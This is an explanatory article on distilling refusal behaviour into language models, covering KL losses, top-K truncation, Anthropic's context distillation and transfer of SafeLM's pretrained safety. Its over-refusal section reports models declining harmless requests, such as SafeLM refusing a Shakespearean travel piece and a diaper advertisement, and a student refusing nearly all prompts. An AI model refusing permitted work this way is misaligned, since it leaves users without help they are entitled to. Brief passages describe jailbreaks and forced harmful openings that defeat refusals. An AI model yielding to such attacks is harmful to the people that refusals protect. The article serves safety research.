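# Distilling refusals from a safety-tuned teacher into a language model with log-probability targets and KL regularisation

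## How a teacher's token probabilities become a training target

Refusal distillation teaches a language model (the student) to decline harmful requests by training it to copy the predictions of another model (the teacher) that already declines them. At each point in a reply, training pushes the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's, so the student learns more than the teacher's finished answers. Training on refusals can also disturb the student's other behaviour, so many versions of the method add a second term to the loss to keep its behaviour on ordinary requests close to what it was before training.

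### Base models, safety tuning and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

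Developers usually go on to instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, and safety tuning, which teaches it to refuse some of them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should politely refuse when asked to help with a dangerous act, such as building a bomb. Instruction tuning does not always come with safety tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official instruction-tuned release, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful queries.

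Base models now vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that they do not refuse such requests, although *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) noted that they refuse some. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base checkpoints on 200 plainly worded harmful requests. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. A likely reason for these refusals is that pretraining data now often contains safety examples, or has had harmful material filtered out. A base model that does not refuse a request does not necessarily comply with it either. Falcon3-7B-Base had an unsafe rate of 0.73 in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), but much of that output was degenerate continuation rather than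 compliance.

The outcome of a distillation experiment is hard to interpret without knowing what the student could do beforehand, and the term "base model" can mislead readers about this. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) uses it for any checkpoint where training begins, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has already had instruction and safety tuning. It is clearer to keep "base model" for a model with pretraining only, and to call the student before distillation the "starting model", whatever its earlier training.

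Refusals are formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two safety-tuned models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The opening also strongly affects the rest of the reply. The base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases when it wrote the whole reply, but in only 2.1% when the experimenters started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The first token of the reply is therefore useful for examining how distillation works.

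### A sampled refusal against a full distribution

The simplest way to use a safety-tuned teacher is to have it write a refusal to a harmful prompt, such as a request for instructions on breaking into a house, and train the student on that text. Each token in the refusal is then a hard label, meaning the target is 1 for that token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. This method needs only the teacher's text. A log-probability target requires access to the teacher's output layer, because the label at each position is the probability or log-probability the teacher assigned to every token in the vocabulary.

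The idea goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which dealt mainly with image and speech recognition. The paper argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being mistaken for a carrot, and a student can learn from the difference. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the soft targets of a larger network, which itself made 67. Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias value, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the larger network gave to "3" for images of other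 digits.

It is not obvious how much of this advantage carries over to refusals. Hinton and colleagues claimed that soft targets provide more information per example and less noise in the gradient when they have high entropy, that is, when the teacher spreads its probability widely. A safety-tuned teacher concentrates its probability at the start of a refusal. If it puts 0.95 on opening with a refusal and 0.05 on anything else, the entropy of that choice is only 0.20 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), compared with 0.69 for an even split. Averaged over many samples, hard labels at that position give the same gradient as the full distribution. But with only one sampled reply per prompt, about one prompt in twenty gets a label that does not open with a refusal, and unless someone filters it out, it pushes the student away from refusing. Training on the full distribution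 avoids this sampling error and also shows the student how the teacher divides its probability between "I cannot", "I apologize" and other openings. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) calls targets of this kind "soft refusal labels", and Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, prefer them to a single sampled response because they carry a richer safety signal. However, a student that matches the teacher exactly also copies its weaknesses, including, in this example, the 5% chance of opening with something other than a refusal.

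### Forward and reverse KL

Training needs a single number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. The order matters, because P supplies the weights. Forward KL is KL(teacher || student): the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, so the penalty is heavy where the student gives low probability to something the teacher favours. Reverse KL is KL(student || teacher), and its penalty is heavy where the student gives high probability to something the teacher avoids.

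Take the first reply token again, and sort the whole vocabulary into tokens that open a refusal and tokens that do not. The teacher refuses with probability 0.95 and an untrained student with probability 0.01. Then

forward KL = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.99) = 4.33 − 0.15 ≈ 4.18 nats,

reverse KL = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.95) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.05) = −0.05 + 2.96 ≈ 2.91 nats.

Nearly all of the forward figure comes from the refusal openings, to which the student assigns only 1% of its probability, and nearly all of the reverse figure comes from the other openings, which get the remaining 99%. The forward figure is larger here, but the order changes as the student refuses more often. Once it refuses half the time, forward KL has fallen to 0.49 nats and reverse KL only to 0.83. The 0.01 is also illustrative, and the Qwen base checkpoint above would start near the other end of the range.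 Sorting tokens into two groups hides differences within each group, so both divergences are at least as large over the full vocabulary.

Forward and reverse KL would lead to the same result if the student could reproduce the teacher exactly, but real students can't, so the choice between them matters. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) observe in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that forward KL requires the student to cover the teacher's whole distribution, and that a small student may then place probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on part of that distribution, which makes its outputs less varied. For refusals, *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues for reverse KL because the aim is to take probability away from unsafe replies, and the student doesn't need to learn every acceptable way to refuse. A drawback of reverse KL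 is that its gradient is weak for tokens to which the student gives almost no probability, and refusals may well be that unlikely before training.

### The two-term loss and one step of training

Write c for a context, meaning the prompt together with the reply tokens so far. T(·|c), S(·|c) and R(·|c) are the next-token distributions of the teacher, the student and a frozen reference model. The general loss is

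L = mean over harmful contexts of D( T(·|c), S(·|c) ) + λ · mean over safe contexts of KL( R(·|c) || S(·|c) ).

D is the divergence from the safety teacher, which may be forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture. The harmful contexts come from prompts that the student should refuse, and the safe contexts come from ordinary prompts. The second term is the KL anchor, and its reference is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the anchor relative to the first term. At λ = 0, nothing in the loss protects ordinary behaviour, and when λ is very large, training hardly changes the student. Training updates only the student's weights.

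One step of training runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a small batch of harmful prompts and another of safe prompts.
2. It obtains a reply to each, either from a stored file or by having one of the models write it.
3. It runs the teacher over the harmful prompts with their replies, and the reference over the safe ones. A single pass over a finished text gives the distribution at every position, so a reply of fifty tokens yields fifty targets.
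4. It runs the student over the same texts.
5. At each position in the reply it computes the divergence between the student's distribution and the target. It leaves out the positions in the prompt, averages each group, multiplies the safe average by λ and adds the two.
6. It works out how the sum would change with each of the student's weights and moves them all a little way downhill.

If the reference is a copy of the starting model, the anchor and its gradient are both zero at the first step because the student and the reference still give identical predictions. Once the refusal term moves the student away from the reference, the anchor pulls it back, more strongly the further it has moved.

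Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a loss of this form, L = L_h + λ_b · L_b, to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded or extended to get past safety training. The same frozen checkpoint serves as both teacher and reference. For the harmful term, the teacher receives the original request, sometimes with an instruction saying that the request is harmful, while the student receives the jailbreak version. For the anchor, both receive the same harmless prompt from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The anchor uses reverse KL instead of the forward KL in the general form above, and the student generates the replies for both terms. Such variations are common, so two methods described as using a "KL penalty" may penalise different things.

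### Whose text the student learns from

The loss compares distributions only in the contexts that the replies provide, so researchers have to decide where the replies come from. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on fixed text or on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and the teacher scores each of its tokens. The source of the text and the direction of the KL are separate choices, but researchers often change both together. Shang and colleagues, for example, pair teacher-written text with forward KL and student-written text with reverse KL, so comparing the two arms alone cannot show which change caused a difference in results.

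Off-policy training takes less compute, because one can score the text once and reuse the scores. Its weakness is that the student trains on good replies but later has to continue from its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) relates this to an older result on imitation learning, which shows that in the worst case, a small error rate on the expert's examples leads to a total error that grows with the square of the task's length, since each mistake takes the learner further from its training examples.

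If every training reply is a refusal from its first word, the loss is never computed on a context in which the student has already begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues assume that a model's predictions in different contexts can vary independently. They prove that, for a compliant opening that never appears in training, there are two models with exactly the same training loss, one of which always returns to a refusal after that opening while the other never does. Real networks share weights between contexts, so training on refusals can still affect what the student does after such an opening, but minimising the loss does not require this. Tests by Qi and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak in the safety-tuned models of 2024. When they forced these models to begin with the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening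 grew longer.

On-policy text fills this gap only if the student produces such openings. Agarwal and colleagues assume a student that can already generate text of adequate quality, and all of theirs had been through supervised fine-tuning. A base model that answers a request with aimless run-on text gives the teacher little worth scoring, and the teacher can also be unreliable when it has to continue incoherent text. Most on-policy training also treats the student's reply as fixed and does not compute how a change in the weights would have altered it. Agarwal and colleagues adopted this simplification because it makes training stable and computationally efficient.

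### What happens to the probabilities outside the top K

Storing a teacher's full token distributions takes a lot of space. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, note that current vocabularies run from 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the teacher's values for the full vocabulary take up 303,872 bytes at each position, while those for the 256 most probable tokens take up 1,536. Practitioners therefore almost always keep only the top K tokens, with K between 10 and 128 in the studies Khanbayov and Kurban collected. The probability of the remaining tokens is called the tail mass. Practitioners can drop it, rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one, or pool the tail mass into a single extra entry.

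Rescaling is popular, but *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that it inflates the teacher's probabilities for the kept tokens and discards rare tokens that happened to be correct. Khanbayov and Kurban also prove that, when the teacher chooses the list, the rescaled loss does not constrain the student's tail mass. In their example with twelve tokens and K = 4, the teacher and student start with identical distributions, with 0.20 of the probability in the tail. Lowering the student's four kept logits by the same amount can triple its tail mass to 0.60 without changing the proportions among the kept tokens. The rescaled loss is then still zero, although the true forward KL has risen to 0.335 nats.

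This could be a serious problem with a safety teacher. Suppose the teacher's top K tokens on a harmful prompt are all refusal openings, with a combined probability of 0.95. A student that puts only 0.01 on those openings, in the same proportions, and 0.99 on "Sure" and similar tokens has a rescaled loss of exactly zero at that position. Pooling the remaining probability into one extra entry fixes this. The calculation is then the same as in the two-group example above, with a forward KL of 4.18 nats and a reverse KL of 2.91. Akhondzadeh and colleagues pool the tail in this way.

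Khanbayov and Kurban measured this problem in practice by training Llama-3.2-1B (a base model, judging by its name) from Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary text, with K = 256 and rescaling. The student's tail mass ended at 0.078, compared with 0.047 for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 0.022 for the teacher. Adding the usual loss on the correct next token shrank the gap about fourfold, and in their off-policy runs the whole effect was smaller than the effect of choosing a different pair of models. They did not test refusals.

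### What the anchor says about perplexity

The KL anchor has an exact meaning in terms of perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower means better predicted. Take a text that the reference model itself wrote by sampling from its own distribution. In any context, the student's expected negative log-probability, or cross-entropy, is −Σ R(v) log S(v). Adding and subtracting Σ R(v) log R(v) splits it in two:

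−Σ R(v) log S(v) = −Σ R(v) log R(v) + Σ R(v) log( R(v) / S(v) ).

The student's cross-entropy against the reference equals the reference's entropy plus KL(reference || student). Song and Zheng give the same identity with the teacher in place of the reference. Because the teacher is frozen, its entropy is constant, so training on its soft labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL.

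If the reference's entropy is 2.00 nats per token, its perplexity on its own text is e^2.00 = 7.39. A student with an average KL of 0.05 nats per token has a cross-entropy of 2.05 on that text and a perplexity of e^2.05 = 7.77. The rise is about 5% whatever the entropy, because a KL of 0.05 multiplies perplexity by e^0.05.

This holds for text sampled from the reference and for forward KL, but it doesn't constrain the student on other text. On a newspaper article or a proof written by a person, the student's perplexity may be much higher than the reference's, or even lower, because the sum is then weighted by the distribution of human text instead of R. The student is also unconstrained on harmful prompts, which the safe set deliberately excludes. Distillation on harmless instructions can weaken refusals while improving task performance, as *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge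 Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found in students that were already safety-tuned.

A small average KL also doesn't guarantee that the student can still do what the reference could. An average of 0.05 nats per token over a thousand tokens adds up to 50 nats. That total could come from slight changes of phrasing throughout, or from just twelve positions where the mismatch is as bad as the untrained student's at the first refusal token, with perfect agreement at the other 988. If those twelve tokens are the digits in a calculation, the answers will be wrong but perplexity will barely change. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, measured KL separately on safety data and general data, and took the very low figure on general data to demonstrate that the model's performance was intact. The figure is good evidence that the model's predictions on those texts had hardly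 changed, but only testing it on problems can show whether it can still solve them.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues, use the term only for prompts that contain an actual attack and call the figure for plain requests a harmfulness rate, but many use ASR for both. The figures depend on the judge, now usually another language model, that decides which answers count as harmful. A judge can count rambling as harm, as happened with the Falcon base model, which had an unsafe rate of 0.73. A student could also have a very low ASR because training damaged it so badly that it can no longer write a usable answer to anything.

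ASR has a more basic flaw as a sole measure: all of its test prompts are harmful. A model that answers every message with "I cannot help with that" never gives a harmful answer, so its ASR is a perfect 0%, and it is useless. Such models exist. *SafeSteer* (2026) built its safety teacher by steering a model's internal activity towards refusal, and this teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. (Its students did not pick up the habit.)

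Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, must therefore be measured separately. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures it as the share of prompts that the model refuses, openly or by evasion, using 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, two collections of requests that sound sensitive but are safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples from SafeLM, a model with safety material in its pretraining data. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was not appropriate, and would not help with an advertisement for diapers because it concerned children's products.

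A student can also over-refuse when its teacher does not. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into the smaller, instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless prompts. With a loss that compares the probabilities of whole replies, the student learned to refuse nearly all prompts, harmless and harmful, so its ASR alone would have looked very good. Refusals are short and similar, so once a reply begins as a refusal, two models easily agree on the rest, and a loss over whole replies rewards that agreement. When Strauss and colleagues instead compared the models token by token, as the two-term loss does, refusals of harmless requests fell towards the teacher's level while refusals of harmful ones rose.

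## Anthropic's context distillation, 2021–2022

In an early form of the method, the teacher and the student could be the same model. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that a base model behaved much more like an assistant when a long prompt came before the user's message. They then trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt, and called this context distillation. The prompt is a privileged context, meaning an instruction that only the teacher sees. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) treats the fixed-prompt version as a special case of a wider framework, and notes that several researchers arrived at variants of the idea independently.

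The prompt was fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a human and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. They called it the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest and harmless", although no conversation shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The students were all base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (52B), pretrained on 400 billion tokens.

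The HHH prompt filled roughly four-fifths of the models' 8,192-token context window, leaving only about 1,500 tokens for each conversation.

### Fine-tuning on a prompt and conditioning on it

Training the model on the prompt's text with the usual next-token loss would be a simpler way to get the prompt into the weights, but the model would soon overfit because fourteen conversations are a tiny dataset. Fine-tuning also has a different effect from prompting. If C is the prompt and X is any other text, fine-tuning on C changes P(X) by making texts resembling C more probable, while placing C before X gives P(X|C), the probability that X follows C, without changing the weights.

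Askell and colleagues illustrated this with the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63. A model with this list in its context gives very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text. It learns to continue a count that has already begun, with very high confidence after enough fine-tuning, but it never learns that the first numbers should be 64 and 65. Similarly, fine-tuning on the HHH prompt makes a model more likely to write conversations like those fourteen, whereas the researchers wanted a model that behaves as if those conversations were in its context.

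The context distillation loss aims at this directly:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) || p_θ(X) ).

Here p₀ is the frozen starting model, p_θ is the student, C is the fixed prompt and X is text from a large corpus, such as the pretraining data. The loss is a forward KL, computed token by token. X provides only the contexts for comparing the two models, and the labels come from the teacher.

Suppose that C is the list up to 63 and X is a newspaper article that begins with "The". At the first position, the target is the teacher's prediction straight after 63, which puts most of its probability on 64, so the student learns to begin with 64. At the second position, both models have read "The", and the student learns what the teacher expects next. But very few articles begin with 64, so training almost never covers what should come after the student's own first token, which is the weakness of off-policy distillation.

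### The recipe

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step procedure in an appendix.

1. They put the HHH prompt in front of many passages of text. Half of the passages came from the pretraining data, each placed after a label that opens a new human turn. The other half came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, with the question as the human's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.
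2. They ran a 52B base model over each passage with its prompt. For every token after the prompt, they stored the 50 highest log-probabilities and the positions of those tokens in the vocabulary.
3. They ran the student over the same passages without the prompt and minimised the KL divergence between the stored values and the student's predictions. A 51st category held the combined probability of all the other tokens.

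The extra category is the pooled tail described in the previous section. Storing only 50 values per token made the method practical. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so at two bytes per value, the full distributions for 350 million tokens of training text would take up about 46 terabytes. Fifty log-probabilities per token, with their positions in the vocabulary, take up about 70 gigabytes.

Bai and colleagues trained on 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining. They used batches of 32 sequences and a learning rate that started at 0.05 times the pretraining rate and fell linearly to zero. If the sequences were about 1,500 tokens long, as in 2021, training took roughly 7,300 updates.

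The same 52B model supplied the targets for students of every size, so only the 52B student fits the formula above, in which p₀ is the student's own starting model. That student's loss fell very low because it was learning to match its own predictions with the prompt. The smallest student had to imitate a model 4,000 times its size. It could learn some of the larger model's general knowledge as well as the effect of the prompt, and a gain over its starting model could come from either.

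The loss has no separate KL term to keep the student close to its original predictions, but the web text in the training data probably had that effect on the 52B student. Well into a long web page, the polite conversations in the teacher's prompt should have little influence on the next word, so the teacher's targets would be close to the student's original predictions. Training a smaller student on the same text moves its predictions away from where they started and towards those of the 52B model.

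### The cost on LAMBADA

Askell and colleagues checked for lost ability with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage of fiction. Both the prompt and context distillation lowered the score slightly, and the drop did not depend much on model size. Formatting changed the scores much more than the prompt did. For example, models did far worse on a version of the test with odd spacing and punctuation than on a tidier one. The small drop is reassuring, but it could reflect how the model handled the format as much as any loss of ability, and predicting single words tests only a narrow skill.

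They also tested Python programming, where the prompt worsened the performance of the smaller models and improved that of the models with 13B and 52B parameters. Those tests used the prompt itself, on models with further training on code, so they don't measure how much distillation reduces performance.

### Harmlessness and toxicity

The researchers wrote about 200 comparisons to measure the benefits, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each comparison pairs a query with a better and a worse reply, and the model scores a point if it favours the better one. Context distillation improved these scores and did better than fine-tuning on the prompt. Its advantage over fine-tuning became much smaller when the researchers gave both models a short prompt at test time. Two example conversations were enough to help the fine-tuned model, so part of the advantage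 may have come from recognising the conversation format.

With the HHH prompt, larger models also did better on the harmlessness comparisons. Askell and colleagues took this as a sign of generalisation, since the prompt contains no refusals, and reported that prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour in conversation. This suggests that the teacher had some tendency to refuse, which the student could copy. But choosing between two finished replies is easier than writing a refusal, and these scores do not measure how often a distilled model would help with a dangerous request.

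To test toxicity, the researchers took 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them labelled toxic, and sampled 25 model-written continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. An automated detector scored the continuations. Without any intervention, average toxicity rose with model size. Prompting and context distillation lowered it by similar amounts when the opening was not toxic. For toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and the larger reduction appeared only at around 12B parameters.

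Two details weaken this result. The prompted and distilled models were asked to complete each opening with something non-toxic, so some of the improvement may come from that request. Also, when the researchers scored the most toxic of the 25 continuations instead of the average, toxic openings produced lower scores only in the larger models, and the smaller models got worse.

People who used the models slightly preferred prompted models to distilled ones. In comparisons of helpfulness and honesty, the distilled 13B and 52B models each won 46% of the time against a model of the same size prompted with all fourteen example conversations. Askell and colleagues called this small difference weak evidence that distillation had reduced performance. Models prompted with only one conversation won 44% and 47%, so distilling all fourteen into the weights worked about as well as keeping one in the prompt.

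### Training without harmful prompts

The training data had no dedicated set of harmful requests. Web pages and answers about programming or cookery rarely give an assistant reason to refuse, so the loss mostly compared teacher and student in contexts where neither would refuse. Any refusals the student learned had to generalise from the assistant's broader style. This makes context distillation a precursor to refusal distillation, which applies the same kind of loss to much more specific data. The main measures of the distilled models did not include attack success rate or over-refusal.

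Anthropic introduced harmful requests at the next stage of training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies from the distilled 52B model and choose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. This produced 42,000 comparisons, alongside 44,000 in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. The researchers used such comparisons to train preference models, which score replies, and then used reinforcement learning to train the distilled models to produce high-scoring replies. They described context distillation as "much more like simple prompting" than a training stage in its own right, and relied on human feedback to teach the assistant to refuse.

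### The prompted teacher as a ceiling

The loss does not reward the student for outperforming the prompted teacher, so the student also copies any weaknesses that the prompt does not fix. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) state that context distillation theoretically cannot surpass the original model with its system prompt. They also warn that training on KL divergence may make the model's replies less varied.

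Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how much context distillation can reduce harm when the prompts do test for it. The students were Llama 2 base models already instruction-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. A separate model scored the harm in their replies on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with lower scores meaning less harm. Context distillation reduced the 7B student's score from 6.28 to 3.58 and the 13B student's from 6.05 to 0.04. It is unclear whether matching probabilities produced these gains, because Liu and colleagues describe their context distillation baseline in one place as supervised training on the prompted model's replies and in another as the KL loss.

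Their own method trains on pairs of replies with a preference objective, which can reward a reply for being better than the teacher's usual one. GPT-4 preferred the resulting 7B model to the prompted 7B model in 47% of comparisons and the prompted model in 18%. This supports the idea that a different loss can raise a student above the teacher's usual level, although the judge was another language model.

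### From fixed text to the student's own text

Later researchers kept the hidden prompt but changed the source of the training text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, 2026) object to the older method's fixed text and forward KL for the reasons given in the previous section. In their version, the student answers without the prompt, the teacher reads the prompt and that answer, and training minimises the reverse KL at each token. In the counting example, the student would write 64 and then be trained towards the teacher's prediction for the next number.

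Ye and colleagues tested this on a safety task in which models classify text from hate-speech and social-media datasets, using instruction-tuned models as students. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct classified 30.7% of test cases correctly without the system prompt and 69.5% with it. Without the prompt, it reached 83.3% after off-policy distillation and 83.1% after on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation scored higher than off-policy distillation on the other two models, by 2.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Like Shang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues changed both the source of the text and the direction of the KL, so the cause of these gains is unclear.

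Every distilled student in this test, even those trained with the older method, scored higher than the same starting model given the prompt. The ceiling that Liu and colleagues describe therefore applies to the training objective and does not strictly limit accuracy on a task. A student that copies its teacher imperfectly can be more accurate, perhaps because training on many examples of one task makes it apply the instructions more consistently. Classifying hateful text is also a different skill from refusing harmful requests. For refusals, Shang and colleagues argue for training on student-written text because the teacher can then correct replies it would be unlikely to write itself. The self-teaching methods ThinkSafe and OPSA use safety instructions as the hidden prompt.

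## Moving safety from SafeLM into ordinary base models

The teacher in Anthropic's experiments was an ordinary base model given a helpful prompt. Shang and colleagues instead used SafeLM, which had safety material in its pretraining data, and tried to transfer its behaviour to base models pretrained without such material. They call safety acquired during pretraining "native safety", and its main attraction is durability. Developers often train a finished model further on a harmless task, such as mathematics, and a model that learned to refuse only after pretraining tends to refuse less often as a result. This further training weakens SafeLM's refusals much less. But a model like SafeLM has to be pretrained from scratch, which is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Shang and colleagues tested whether distillation could transfer the durability along with the refusals.

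### A teacher pretrained on rewritten web text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Pretraining* how they made SafeLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for risk from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3 so that sensitive facts came with an explanation. In one example, a web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten texts form SafeWeb, a dataset of about 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons (RefuseWeb), and then turned those dialogues into educational articles (Moral Education).

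To see which data mattered, Maini and colleagues pretrained several versions of the model and gave each the same instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the data were refusals. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR was 38.8% for the version pretrained on unfiltered text. Keeping only documents with a risk score of 0 raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the training data then contained too little unsafe material for the model to learn how to respond to it. The ASR was 33.6% with the rewritten documents, 25.1% when the refusal dialogues were added, and 20.0% when the moral education articles were added too. It was about 8% for another version, in which a special tag marked harmful passages during pretraining. The public base checkpoint that Shang and colleagues used as their teacher seems to be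 the version without tags. Its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, gives a training total of 600 billion tokens, and the checkpoint's name lists only the rewritten, refusal and moral education data.

SafeLM is safe but not very capable. After instruction tuning, it answered 26.56% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%, and solved 5.31% of GSM8K problems. A control model that Maini and colleagues pretrained on unfiltered text scored just 27.4% on MMLU and 7.0% on GSM8K, so most of SafeLM's weakness comes from parts of its pretraining other than the safety data, although Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may reduce general ability. SmolLM2-1.7B, which Shang and colleagues treat as SafeLM's ordinary counterpart, is the same size but much stronger, and *SmolLM2* (2025) credits its results to curated datasets, data mixtures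 and training stages. The two models differ in more than their safety data, so comparing them cannot show exactly what the safety data contributed.

### The loss

The students were SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. Shang and colleagues describe all three as pretrained only, so they are base models. One table of sample replies in their appendix lists the initial model as SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned release, but they consistently give the base model when describing the experiments. The teacher, which scores the student's replies, is also a base model with no instruction tuning.

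Training is on-policy. The student receives a prompt of up to 256 tokens from SafeWeb, RefuseWeb or Moral Education and writes two replies of up to 256 tokens each. The teacher then scores every token of those replies. With S for the student, T for the teacher and c for the context, as before, the safety loss is

L_safe = mean over student-written replies of Σ KL( S₁₆(·|c) || T₁₆(·|c) ),

where the sum runs over the positions in the reply. The subscript means that the loss keeps only the 16 tokens the student finds most probable and rescales both distributions to sum to one over those tokens. The direction is reverse KL, and the choice of whose top tokens to keep follows from it. As Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains, reverse KL normally uses the student's most probable tokens and forward KL the teacher's.

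This choice has a drawback for a base model that rarely refuses. Suppose one refusal opening is among the student's 16 candidates, with a rescaled probability of 0.05 under the student and 0.95 under the teacher. If both models give the other 15 the same relative probabilities, the reverse KL is 2.65 nats, which pushes the student strongly towards refusing. But if the refusal opening ranks seventeenth, the loss leaves it out. The loss is then zero if both models give the 16 candidates the same relative probabilities, however high a probability the teacher gives the refusal.

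The other part of the objective makes this less likely to happen. The full loss is

L = 0.7 · L_safe + 0.3 · L_instr,

where L_instr is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on finished answers from three instruction datasets. One is UltraChat, and the other two, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, are safety datasets. Their refusals raise the probability of refusal openings directly, even for a student that would never produce one unprompted, and once those openings enter the top 16, the teacher's preference for them starts to count.

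L_instr replaces the KL anchor in the general two-term loss, but it uses no reference model and teaches a base model to follow instructions. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B without it, average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell from 51.10% to 47.35%, and the rise in ASR after later fine-tuning grew from 9.87 to 13.49 points. The instruction data therefore helped preserve safety as well as ability. The weight of 0.7 gave the smallest rise in ASR of the values tested. They chose it using the same kind of measurement that they report as their main result, so that result may slightly overstate how well the method works.

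### Matching models with different tokenizers

Comparing probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to use the same vocabulary. SafeLM and SmolLM2 do, but the Llama models split text differently. In one example from Shang and colleagues, a refusal mentions ammonium nitrate. SafeLM's tokenizer has a single token for "ammonium", while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium", so every later token in the sentence is shifted by one position.

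In *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024) introduced the Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) loss for models with different vocabularies. ULD pairs tokens by position and cuts the longer sequence to match the shorter one. At each position, it sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest, pads the shorter list with zeros and adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that sorting discards the information about which token each probability belongs to.

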